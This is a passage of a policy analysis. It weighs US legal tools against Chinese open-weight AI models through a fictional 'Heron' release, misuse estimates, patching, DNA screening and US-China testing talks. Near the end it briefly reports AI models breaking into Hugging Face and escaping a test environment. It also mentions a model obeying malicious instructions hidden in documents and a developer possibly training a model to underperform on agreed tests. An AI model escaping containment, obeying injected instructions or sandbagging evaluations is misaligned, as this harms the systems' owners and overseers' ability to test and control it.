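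Export-control letters follow different rules because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the APA. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a Fable customer with employees in Canada is challenging the June order, arguing among other things that Commerce exceeded its authority. That claim doesn't depend on the APA. But Commerce withdrew the order on June 30, a week after the suit began, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

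A challenger can often get an order suspended long before a final judgment if it shows that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory couldn't repair. The plaintiffs in Marland met the harm requirement because they earned up to $12,000 for a single video and couldn't recover lost income from the government. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania suspended the restrictions nationwide because service providers couldn't keep TikTok running for only the three plaintiffs and their followers. Since 2025, the Supreme Court has limited injunctions to what the plaintiffs themselves need. A startup that sued over a ban on Chinese model weights might therefore win permission to use them only for itself, although a court can still set aside an entire agency rule in some cases.

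### Three orders compared

Suppose Commerce used IEEPA to ban a Chinese developer's chatbot app, to bar American companies from hosting the developer's model weights, or to ban downloads of those weights.

| Order | Government's best argument | Challenger's best argument | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the app | Users' data goes to a company under Chinese law | The answers are information, and IEEPA failed against TikTok | Whether answers written for one user are informational materials |
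| Ban on US hosting | It regulates a commercial service inside the United States | The host already keeps data away from the developer | Whether a limit on running an imported model indirectly regulates its import |
| Ban on downloads | Attackers can misuse the model, and no one can recall it | Americans have a right to receive foreign publications | Whether weights are informational materials or speech |

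The ban on the app is the restriction least vulnerable to legal challenge, but it would still face a serious one over the exemption, because the TikTok restrictions failed on that ground. The government could argue that a chatbot writes for one user at a time, whereas TikTok carried videos among millions. Commerce should justify the ban only on data grounds and allow the service to return if an American company takes over running it. The order would then resemble the TikTok law that the Supreme Court upheld.

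The ban on hosting is more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Commerce could argue that the exemption protects imports and that a data center in Virginia imports nothing when it answers a customer in Ohio. But Nichols's newspaper example would weaken that argument if the order's purpose were to stop Americans from using the imported weights. The government also couldn't rely on the data argument, so it would need evidence that the weights pose a danger that a careful host can't control.

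The ban on downloads is the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. It restricts the import directly, affects people who only want to study the model, and has the weakest link between the people it binds and the people who cause harm. IEEPA's prison terms for willful violations would make judges even more cautious about upholding it. The government might win if a court held that weights are neither informational materials nor speech, but it shouldn't issue the order on that assumption.

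### What an act of Congress would cure

The informational-materials exemption limits the president but not Congress, which could prohibit Chinese AI services directly or amend IEEPA to say that model weights are not informational materials. A new law would also remove doubts about whether a Chinese company has an interest in weights it gives away, and it would resolve the major questions objection. Congress doesn't have to follow the APA, and courts give considerable weight to its predictions about national security.

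The 2024 TikTok law lets the president act against other apps under a foreign adversary's control, after public notice and a report. It covers companies whose apps have more than a million monthly users and let users create, share and view content. A chatbot may not qualify, because its users mostly talk to the model rather than to one another. Congress could extend the definition to AI services. That would be simpler than writing a new law, and it would cover the developers' own services without restricting downloaded weights.

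Congress can't remove the First Amendment problem by passing a law. The TikTok law survived in court partly because officials had spent years negotiating with ByteDance over alternatives. Congress then passed it by 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. No comparable record exists yet for Chinese AI models. Even with such a record, a similar law might take effect slowly, since the TikTok law gave companies 270 days before its ban began.

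Senator Hawley's bill would solve the statutory problem but worsen the constitutional one, because the government would have to defend applying it even to harmless models that send no data to China. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes assessing the risk of each model instead of controlling who has access to public information. Its argument is about policy, but a law based on this approach would also be easier to defend in court, because the government could show what danger it had found in the restricted model.

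## A worked case: a newly released open-weight model

Beishan is a fictional AI developer in Shenzhen. On day 0 it announces a model called Heron, says the model is unusually good at building exploits, and starts selling access through its own service. It promises to publish the weights on day 14, and does so. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in much the same way, so an official can estimate how each step would go from real events.

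### Day 0: only Beishan has the model

At first the official has little to go on except Beishan's own test scores, which can mislead. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known vulnerabilities. Axios noted that this beat Anthropic's Fable 5, so an official who relied on the score would have thought GLM-5.3 was ahead. But Z.ai had specifically trained the model on practice cyber tasks, and five weeks later CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

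The government might have tested a similar American model before its release. President Trump's June executive order lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). But the voluntary framework that followed covers only closed American models. CAISI could open an account with Beishan and test Heron through the service. Beishan's filters would be on, so the results would show only a lower bound on what Heron can do. Beishan could also read every request.

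US officials can't stop Beishan from publishing the weights, but they can ask it to delay longer or to include American security firms among its early testers. Beishan might agree if it wants American customers. The two weeks are also enough time for CAISI to reserve computers and testers, and for officials to ask the largest American hosts not to offer Heron until CAISI has results. Agency heads can keep government data off Beishan's service the same day. The administration should also start gathering evidence on how Beishan handles customers' data, because a later order against the service would depend on that evidence.

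Commerce could go further and use the emergency exception in the ICTS rules to forbid American repositories from hosting the weights. That looks unwise, because the main evidence would be a company's promotional claim about its own product, and the files would appear on a Chinese repository anyway.

### Day 14: anyone can have it

Once Beishan posts the weights, a criminal group abroad can download a copy the same day. Within about a week, a recall would be impossible, as it was for GLM-5.3.

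CAISI can now test the model properly. Meanwhile, the official has to decide whether to press the hosts to keep waiting. A few more weeks would inconvenience their customers little, since nobody was using Heron on an American host before day 14. But waiting would be voluntary, so some smaller hosts will probably ignore the request. The official should ask those hosts to at least monitor for attacks.

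Agencies also need to check which models their vendors' tools use. According to a Reuters story on NDTV, a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. A model from Beishan, a less well-known developer, could also end up in a government tool.

### Day 45: the test results arrive

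After Z.ai released the weights, CAISI took 23 days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.3 and 31 days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2. At that pace, Heron's results would arrive between day 37 and day 45. Suppose CAISI finds that Heron is about as capable as GLM-5.3, that users can easily remove its refusals, and that it shows no sign of hidden behavior.

The official can now compare the tools by asking whether each would affect four different users of Heron:

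| Tool | Federal contractor | Company buying access from a US host | Startup running a downloaded copy | Criminal group abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASCSA order | Yes, on federal work | No | No | No |
| ICTS order against Beishan's own service | Only if it uses that service | No | No | No |
| ICTS order against US hosts | Only if it uses one | Yes | No | Only if it uses one |
| ICTS ban on downloading and using Heron | Yes | Yes | Yes, if officials can find it | No |
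| Entity List | No | No | No | No |
| Treasury sanctions | If it deals with Beishan | If its host deals with Beishan | Unclear | No |
| Monitoring and customer checks at US hosts | Only if it uses one | Yes, but it keeps access | No | Only if it uses one |

The ban on downloading and using Heron covers the most Americans, but like a FASCSA order and the other tools, it does not affect a criminal group abroad that runs its own copy.

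The best choice at this point is probably to ask the largest hosts for monitoring and customer checks, warn companies about the specific weaknesses CAISI found, and leave the startup alone. Procurement restrictions would also make sense if agencies or contractors were using Beishan's own service, since their data would go to China.

The decision would be different if CAISI had found that Heron readily obeys malicious instructions hidden in the documents it reads, as DeepSeek's R1 did. The likely victims would then be the companies using the model, and most of them would comply with a restriction that protected them. Commerce would have a good reason to make hosts limit what Heron can access. It could even start an ICTS case, although the waiting periods alone would delay the order until day 131.

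### How long real actions took

The government has acted at very different speeds:

| Action | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive on Fable 5 | Anthropic releases the model, June 9, 2026 | Commerce sends the letter, June 12, 2026 | 3 days |
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 | Z.ai publishes the weights, August 25, 2026 | CAISI publishes its results, September 17, 2026 | 23 days |
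| CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek's models | DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | CAISI publishes its results, fall 2025 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek exclusion from civilian agencies | DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | DHS issues the order, July 24, 2026 | About 18 months |
| Kaspersky prohibition | Justice refers the case, August 25, 2021 | Commerce announces the ban, June 20, 2024 | About 34 months |

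Other countries' tests can help, but they may come later. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 on October 30, 66 days after the weights came out, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute found that the model was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor.

The times in the table aren't perfectly comparable. Kaspersky had been selling software to Americans for years before the Justice Department referred the case, so counting from the referral makes the government look faster than it was. In the DeepSeek case, nobody outside the government knows when the Federal Acquisition Security Council began its work. But ExecutiveGov reports that House members from both parties proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, so officials had heard the basic concern about 17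 months before DHS acted. Cybernews reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's evaluation that year.

In the Kaspersky case, about three-quarters of the 34 months had passed before the company received an initial determination, and it responded within three months, according to The National Law Review. Giving companies less time to respond would have saved little time. Commerce could save much more by collecting evidence on the main Chinese developers before it has a particular model in mind.

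Commerce was fast with Fable because it only had to write to one American company. It can also put a new rule into effect quickly. Its November rule on remote access to chips applied from the day Commerce issued it, though drafting it presumably took much longer. A case against a foreign company is slower. The Korea Times reports that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, in 2024, and US agencies were still investigating in November 2026. The quickest result again came through the American supplier. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked Nvidia for records.

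If open-weight models stay about four months behind the best American ones, a newer release may well have overtaken Heron by the time a slow order takes effect. DeepSeek's exclusion took more than four times as long as that gap, and the Kaspersky ban more than eight times. The size of the gap is uncertain. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, while NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability.

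The time until another open-weight model matches Heron is a more useful number for this decision, and it can be much shorter than four months. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 41 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 did clearly better on ExploitBench.

### Day 180: an order that comes too late for the weights

By day 180, Commerce could have an order ready, modeled on the Kaspersky ban. It would keep Heron out of new American products and end Beishan's service to Americans, but it would not weaken the copies people already have.

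Unlike Kaspersky, which had a business in the United States, Beishan has no office there, so under the order it would lose some customers but little else.

The official should go ahead with the order against Beishan's service if the evidence gathered since day 0 shows a real risk to customers' data. That risk doesn't disappear when a better model comes out. But an order against the weights because of Heron's hacking ability would make little sense if a newer open-weight model hacks just as well. CAISI should test the newer model instead.

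If the hosts have caught many attackers through monitoring, they should continue it and extend it to the newer models. If dependence is the main concern, companies could test whether an American open-weight model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron or Reflection AI's Beam, could replace Heron.

### How much misuse an order would prevent

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much an order against American hosts would achieve:

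misuse prevented = share passing through reachable routes × compliance × (1 − share that switches to another source)

Suppose that 30% of Heron's misuse passes through American hosts, that an order stops 90% of it there, and that 80% of the misuse it stops continues with a private copy, a host abroad or another model. Then the order prevents

0.3 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.054,

or about 5% of the misuse. These inputs are invented, and nobody has published good measurements of them for a real model. The result is an illustration and not a forecast, but changing one input at a time shows which of them matters most:

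| Input | Lower value tried | Misuse prevented | Higher value tried | Misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share through reachable routes (0.3) | 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.6 | 10.8% |
| Compliance (0.9) | 0.6 | 3.6% | 1.0 | 6.0% |
| Share that switches (0.8) | 0.5 | 13.5% | 0.95 | 1.4% |

Compliance matters least, because even if every host complied fully, the order would prevent only 6% of the misuse. Harsher penalties for hosts would therefore achieve almost nothing. The share that switches makes the biggest difference. If it fell from 80% to 50%, the order would prevent two and a half times as much misuse.

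There are good reasons to expect a lot of switching. *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models. When Anthropic suspended Fable in June, South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described an opening for Chinese rivals. PulseAugur's *Z.ai releases open-weight GLM-5.2 coding model amid government clampdown* links to a guide for running GLM-5.2 at home, titled "The Open Model Nobody Can Ban". These examples concern ordinary customers, but an attacker who has just lost access has at least as much reason to switch.

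The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that attackers who switch do just as much damage as before. Some will end up with a worse model or waste time setting up their own. If switching reduced the harm they do by a quarter, the order would prevent

0.3 × 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.108,

or about 11% of the harm.

It is also too optimistic because it ignores delay. Suppose Heron adds to the danger only for the first 120 days after Beishan publishes the weights, and misuse is spread evenly over that time. An ICTS order on day 131 would come 117 days after publication, cover only the last three days, and prevent about 0.1% of the total misuse. If hosts agreed to drop the model on day 45, they would prevent about 4%.

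Neither choice looks good once the official counts the other users. With the same inputs, 90% of the law-abiding customers on American hosts would lose Heron in order to prevent about 5% of the misuse. Monitoring might prevent a similar amount without taking the model away from them. If hosts caught half of the attackers on their systems and 60% of those then moved elsewhere, monitoring would prevent

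0.3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.06,

or 6%. Fewer attackers might switch because a ban tells all of them to leave, while monitoring affects only those who get caught.

The most useful measure is how many attackers carry on after losing access. When a host closes an account for an attempted attack, it could share technical details, such as the servers and malware involved, with CISA and other hosts, which could then check whether the same attacker turned up again. Investigators of serious breaches could also record which model the attacker used, where it ran, and whether the attacker had lost access to another model before. These checks would miss some attackers who moved to private copies, so the count would probably be too low.

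An official can decide in advance what result would justify an order. If it had to prevent at least 15% of the misuse to be worth the disruption, and the other two inputs stayed the same, the share that switches could be at most

1 − 0.15 / (0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.44.

If hosts and investigators could trace even half of the attackers to a new source, the order would fail that test.

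## Reducing harm when the weights are already public

Officials can make the likely targets harder to attack and the materials needed for an attack harder to buy, although no order can weaken a copy of a model that a criminal already has. They can also try to influence what developers, including those in China, publish next.

### Project Glasswing and the wait for patches

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Through a new program, Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic reports that the project has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

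Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 140 days after the announcement. The total doesn't show how many of the flaws developers had fixed by then. If the defenders had found all 10,000 on the first day, developers would have had to fix

10,000 / 140 ≈ 71

a day to finish in time. In reality the defenders found them gradually, so many flaws had much less than 140 days. An official should ask Anthropic how many flaws it and its partners had reported to developers by August 25, how many the developers had confirmed, and how many had a patch. It would be even more useful to know how many users had installed the patches, but nobody can see every computer.

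A model can find a software flaw in hours, but people still do most of the work that follows. Someone has to check that the flaw is real and that nobody has reported it before. The software's developer then has to write a patch and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Many widely used components depend on a few volunteers, who could easily get more reports than they can read. AI models can write patches too, but a careful developer will still want to review them.

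Users then have to install the patch. A phone can do this overnight, but a hospital scanner may need the manufacturer's approval and a power plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown. The developers of Log4j released a first patch within days in December 2021, but the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, predicted the next year that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

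A patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 had such patches when it built its exploits on ExploitBench. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that users had not yet patched. The PHP flaws that Hacktron studied had done little damage by late October, so the prediction had not come true in that case.

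A rough calculation shows where faster work would help. Suppose it takes 90 days to check and fix a flaw, and half of the computers that are still vulnerable install the patch every 30 days. After a head start of 140 days, users have had 50 days to install it, and

(1/2)^(50/30) ≈ 0.31,

or 31%, are still vulnerable. If developers needed only 45 days, the share would fall to 11%. If they still needed 90 days but users installed patches twice as fast, it would fall to 10%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that paying for reviewers and speeding up installation are both worth doing.

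Under a 2021 directive, CISA can require federal civilian agencies to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, usually within two weeks for recent ones. It can't require this of private hospitals, though it could help small ones pay for the work. Operators of machines that can't be patched quickly can disconnect them from the internet or limit which other systems they can connect to. This also gives some protection against flaws that nobody has found yet.

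### Preparing before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In 2025 she argued that governments should use this time to prepare, because they can't permanently stop the capability from spreading. For hacking, the buffer is now about four months. Officials could start a round of repairs as soon as CAISI finds a new capability in a closed American model, instead of waiting for a Chinese developer to announce an open-weight model that has it. In the Heron example, they would have started months before day 0.

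A commentary in Lawfare says governments should plan for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk. It recommends that they concentrate on securing government and private systems, and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". That is probably right in the long run, but a delay can still be useful, provided people use the time to install patches. In the calculation above, 30 more days would cut the share of vulnerable computers from 31% to 16%.

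It is also hard to know when the buffer begins. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without a model like Mythos. The security firm Aisle claimed in June that its AI agents had beaten Mythos in several tests. Aisle is advertising its own product, but if it is right, some attackers could have had similar tools before most defenders began to prepare.

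Treasury Secretary Bessent says American developers' lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The lead gives defenders a warning and better tools, but a small water company outside Glasswing benefits mainly through patches, and only if it installs them.

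Attackers also use weaker models than GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. Preparation therefore can't be limited to what the newest models can do. Four months would also be far too short for biology if, as Amodei fears, defenders need years to respond to a new virus.

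### Screening DNA orders

Someone who used an AI model's advice to build a virus from scratch would need the virus's genetic material. Laboratories usually order custom-made DNA from companies, which have a chance to refuse dangerous orders whichever model the customer used.

A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a match, its staff check who the customer is and why they want the material, and can refuse to ship it. Even short stretches of DNA are distinctive. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of 50 letters can take

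4⁵⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

forms, and a match by pure chance is extremely unlikely. False alarms mostly come from harmless organisms that share some DNA with dangerous relatives. Screeners therefore also check whether the sequence is a better match for a harmless organism.

A determined customer can try to avoid the check by dividing an order among several companies or disguising the pieces. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers had the skill to assemble the fragments, but a beginner probably wouldn't. Customers could also avoid the check by making DNA on small machines in their own laboratories, unless the manufacturers build the check into the machines.

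AI can help people evade screening as well as improve it. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

US rules on screening synthetic DNA orders have been weak. A 2024 federal framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen orders, but it did not cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered his science office, OSTP, to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. As of early 2026, no federal law required every company to screen, though many large ones did so voluntarily. Officials should check whether the rules have changed since.

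A better law would cover all sellers of made-to-order DNA and all makers of the machines that produce it, whoever pays for the order. It would also let companies compare suspicious orders confidentially, so they could spot a customer ordering pieces of a virus from different companies. Even then, screening would not stop someone who got a dangerous organism from nature or from another laboratory.

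### American open-weight models as a substitute

The House committees' first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". A good American open-weight model would let companies run and alter their own copies without depending on a Chinese developer for the next version. They would not necessarily become as dependent on the American developer, because they could keep the weights if it raised its prices or went out of business.

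Nvidia has already organized some of this work through its Nemotron Coalition, which began in March 2026 and shares research, data and computing power to build open models (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Members include the French company Mistral and the Indian company Sarvam, so the alternative isn't purely American, but that matters little if the aim is to depend less on China.

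In July Nvidia started a second group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to develop open security tools with companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. The alliance argues that defenders need models they can inspect and run on their own computers. Hugging Face's experience after its break-in that month supports this.

But attackers can use an American open-weight model too, and its marginal risk depends on what is already available. Publishing a model worse than GLM-5.3 at building exploits would add little to what criminals have, but one as good as Mythos 5 could give them several months' advantage over defenders.

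A government that pays for open models could therefore allow a model to be published only if it is no better at building exploits than the best open-weight model already available, when tested with its refusals removed. Many customers would hardly notice the limit, because a model can answer questions about holiday bookings without being able to break into a browser. The limit would affect developers of coding models more, because writing good software and finding its flaws require overlapping skills.

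Some Chinese developers are trying to separate those skills. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. Moonshot's change may explain why its model failed at the first step of Hacktron's PHP test, but one test doesn't prove it.

Leaving a skill out of a model should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the missing skill rather than just remove the refusals. But further training can add skills, as it did for GLM-5.3, so someone with enough data and computing power could presumably restore much of what Tencent or Moonshot removed.

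Another weakness of the publishing condition is that the limit would rise whenever a Chinese developer published a stronger model. American officials therefore have a direct interest in what the Chinese government allows its companies to release.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. China would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a license for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The list covers a model's weights, source code, architecture and training methods.

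A model would need a license if it met any one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about Chinese technology policy, compared them with the models that Chinese companies had released by October 20:

| Threshold | Chinese models that met it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None. The largest used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ | Misses capable models that need less computing |
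| At least 2 trillion parameters (weights) | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen models | A developer can make the model slightly smaller |
| Among the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking | Rankings often disagree |

GLM-5.3 is far below the second threshold and probably below the first. It could still have met the third, because the ranking can be based on overall performance, a specialized ability, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests a model receives. So the draft could cover a weak but popular model, while a much more dangerous one might fall below the size thresholds.

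Two other entries are closer to what worries American officials. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), China would ban exports of certain AI technology that writes malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. AI that helps find vulnerabilities would need a license if it met certain benchmarks. A general-purpose model may be able to do both, so the restrictions on it would depend largely on how Chinese officials classify it.

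Using a restricted model through an app or API would not count as an export, but installing it on computers abroad would. This could work against American efforts to protect data, because if Chinese companies had trouble getting licenses for foreign hosts, more Americans might send their data to the developers' own services.

### What has happened since October

Since October 16, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, even if they had already begun the transfer. These exports include licensing a model's weights to a foreign customer. Registration is meant to inform the government of what companies are exporting, and it doesn't give them permission to export. The bans and license requirements are still only proposals.

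ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that required registration while still in draft. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, so the Chinese government may want to know about open releases. If so, it is collecting the kind of records that American officials lack.

The public comment period ended on November 15. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. That suggests, but doesn't prove, that the ministries had not yet issued a final version.

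Some companies changed their releases anyway. Besides the reductions by Tencent and Moonshot, Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson connect these moves to the draft and other government signals. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to withhold the weights, because it can charge for access through its own cloud. In early November, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

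### Whether the controls would stop open releases

The draft's exemption for public technology protects models already released, such as GLM-5.3, but it is less clear how the draft would apply to a company about to publish a model for the first time. The Commerce Ministry has promised faster licensing for open-source technology, with immediate clearance once a company files. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, says it isn't clear what that would mean in practice.

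If clearance really is automatic, the Chinese government would gain little more from the controls than advance notice of a release. But the promise covers only technologies that need a license, not those China would ban, so the government could still stop a release by deciding that the model counted as an attack tool. A developer that feared this might withhold the weights, remove the model's hacking skills before release, or hurry to publish before the rules took effect.

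The Chinese government's stated reasons include safety and advantage. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the list protects national security and prevents core technology from leaving the country. Officials say the revision is routine and isn't directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

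The proposed ban on attack tools is good evidence of concern about safety, as is a ban on exporting methods that make disease-causing microbes more dangerous. But the draft also covers chip designs, large computing clusters and solar technology, which have much more to do with competition. A top-ten ranking measures how competitive a model is, not how much harm it can do. ChinaTalk says that in recent years the list has mostly covered technologies that give China leverage over other countries, such as rare-earth processing.

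The exemption for apps and APIs is consistent with seeking either security or advantage. A developer that runs its own service can monitor and block users, which reduces misuse, but it can also keep its technology secret and its customers paying. Automatic clearance for open releases would be hard to explain if the main goal were preventing misuse. The rules for large models seem to be mostly about advantage, and the ban on attack tools mostly about security.

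For American officials, the effect of a Chinese company withholding its weights matters more than the motive. A company that withholds them for commercial reasons reduces the spread of dangerous models just as much as one that does so for safety, but it may publish the weights of its next model if that becomes more profitable.

### What the dialogue with China has produced

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November. In their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they also promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

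Such a channel could be useful. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at AISI in Britain. If a similar incident affected a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would want to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. In November, however, Bessent still said only that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel.

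In the same speech, he said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, he instead said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

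The US-China agreement to keep humans in control of military AI would be valuable if both militaries followed it, but it has no direct effect on open-weight models. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

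The governments set the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. By then, the dialogue had produced plans for a channel and further talks, but no public commitment on testing.

### What a verifiable testing commitment would need

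The two governments would first have to agree on which models to test. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected the talks to begin with basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. China's draft and several American laws and bills already share a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but no released Chinese model had met it by October. An agreement would therefore need a threshold based on tested abilities, such as building exploits.

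Both sides would also have to send people who can do the work. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recalls that at a 2024 meeting in Geneva, the American team consisted of technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. Bessent and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the current dialogue and also run the trade talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process".

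Published weights would make part of the agreement surprisingly easy to check:

1. The developer finishes the model and gives both governments a hash of the weights.
2. A testing body in the developer's country tests those weights with the refusals removed.
3. It sends the results to the other government at least 30 days before the developer publishes the weights.
4. After publication, the other government downloads the weights, checks that the hash matches and repeats the test.

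The second test would not give exactly the same score. If a model succeeds in 12% of 410 independent attempts, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. For the difference between two such tests it is

√2 × 1.6 ≈ 2.3,

so a gap of more than about 4.5 points would be hard to explain by chance. If the Chinese testers had reported 4% and CAISI then measured 12%, CAISI would have good reason to suspect a false report or a badly run test. It should also include some private tasks, in case the developer had trained the model to do badly on the agreed ones.

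This check can reveal cheating only after everyone can download the model, so it would mainly deter cheating by putting a developer's next release at risk. For example, large American hosts could refuse new models from a developer whose results had proved false. The agreement should also let security teams in both countries work with the model before publication, so that defenders benefit from the 30 days.

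Closed American models are harder to verify, because China can't download them and repeat the test. Its negotiators would probably object to an agreement that subjected Chinese developers to checks that most leading American developers avoided. The United States could offer to share CAISI's results, but China would have to trust them. Letting Chinese testers use the models under supervision would be more convincing, but it would be much harder to win support for this in Washington.

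The United States also doesn't require these tests at home. The August framework is voluntary and covers only closed models, and Trump's June order rules out mandatory approval before release. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Unless US policy changes, his negotiators could promise tests only for companies that volunteer.

China may be able to act sooner because its exporters already have to register. Its Commerce Ministry could require a test result before it automatically clears an open release. China wouldn't need an agreement with the United States to do this, but the United States could encourage it by offering CAISI's methods and early warning of flaws CAISI finds in Chinese models.
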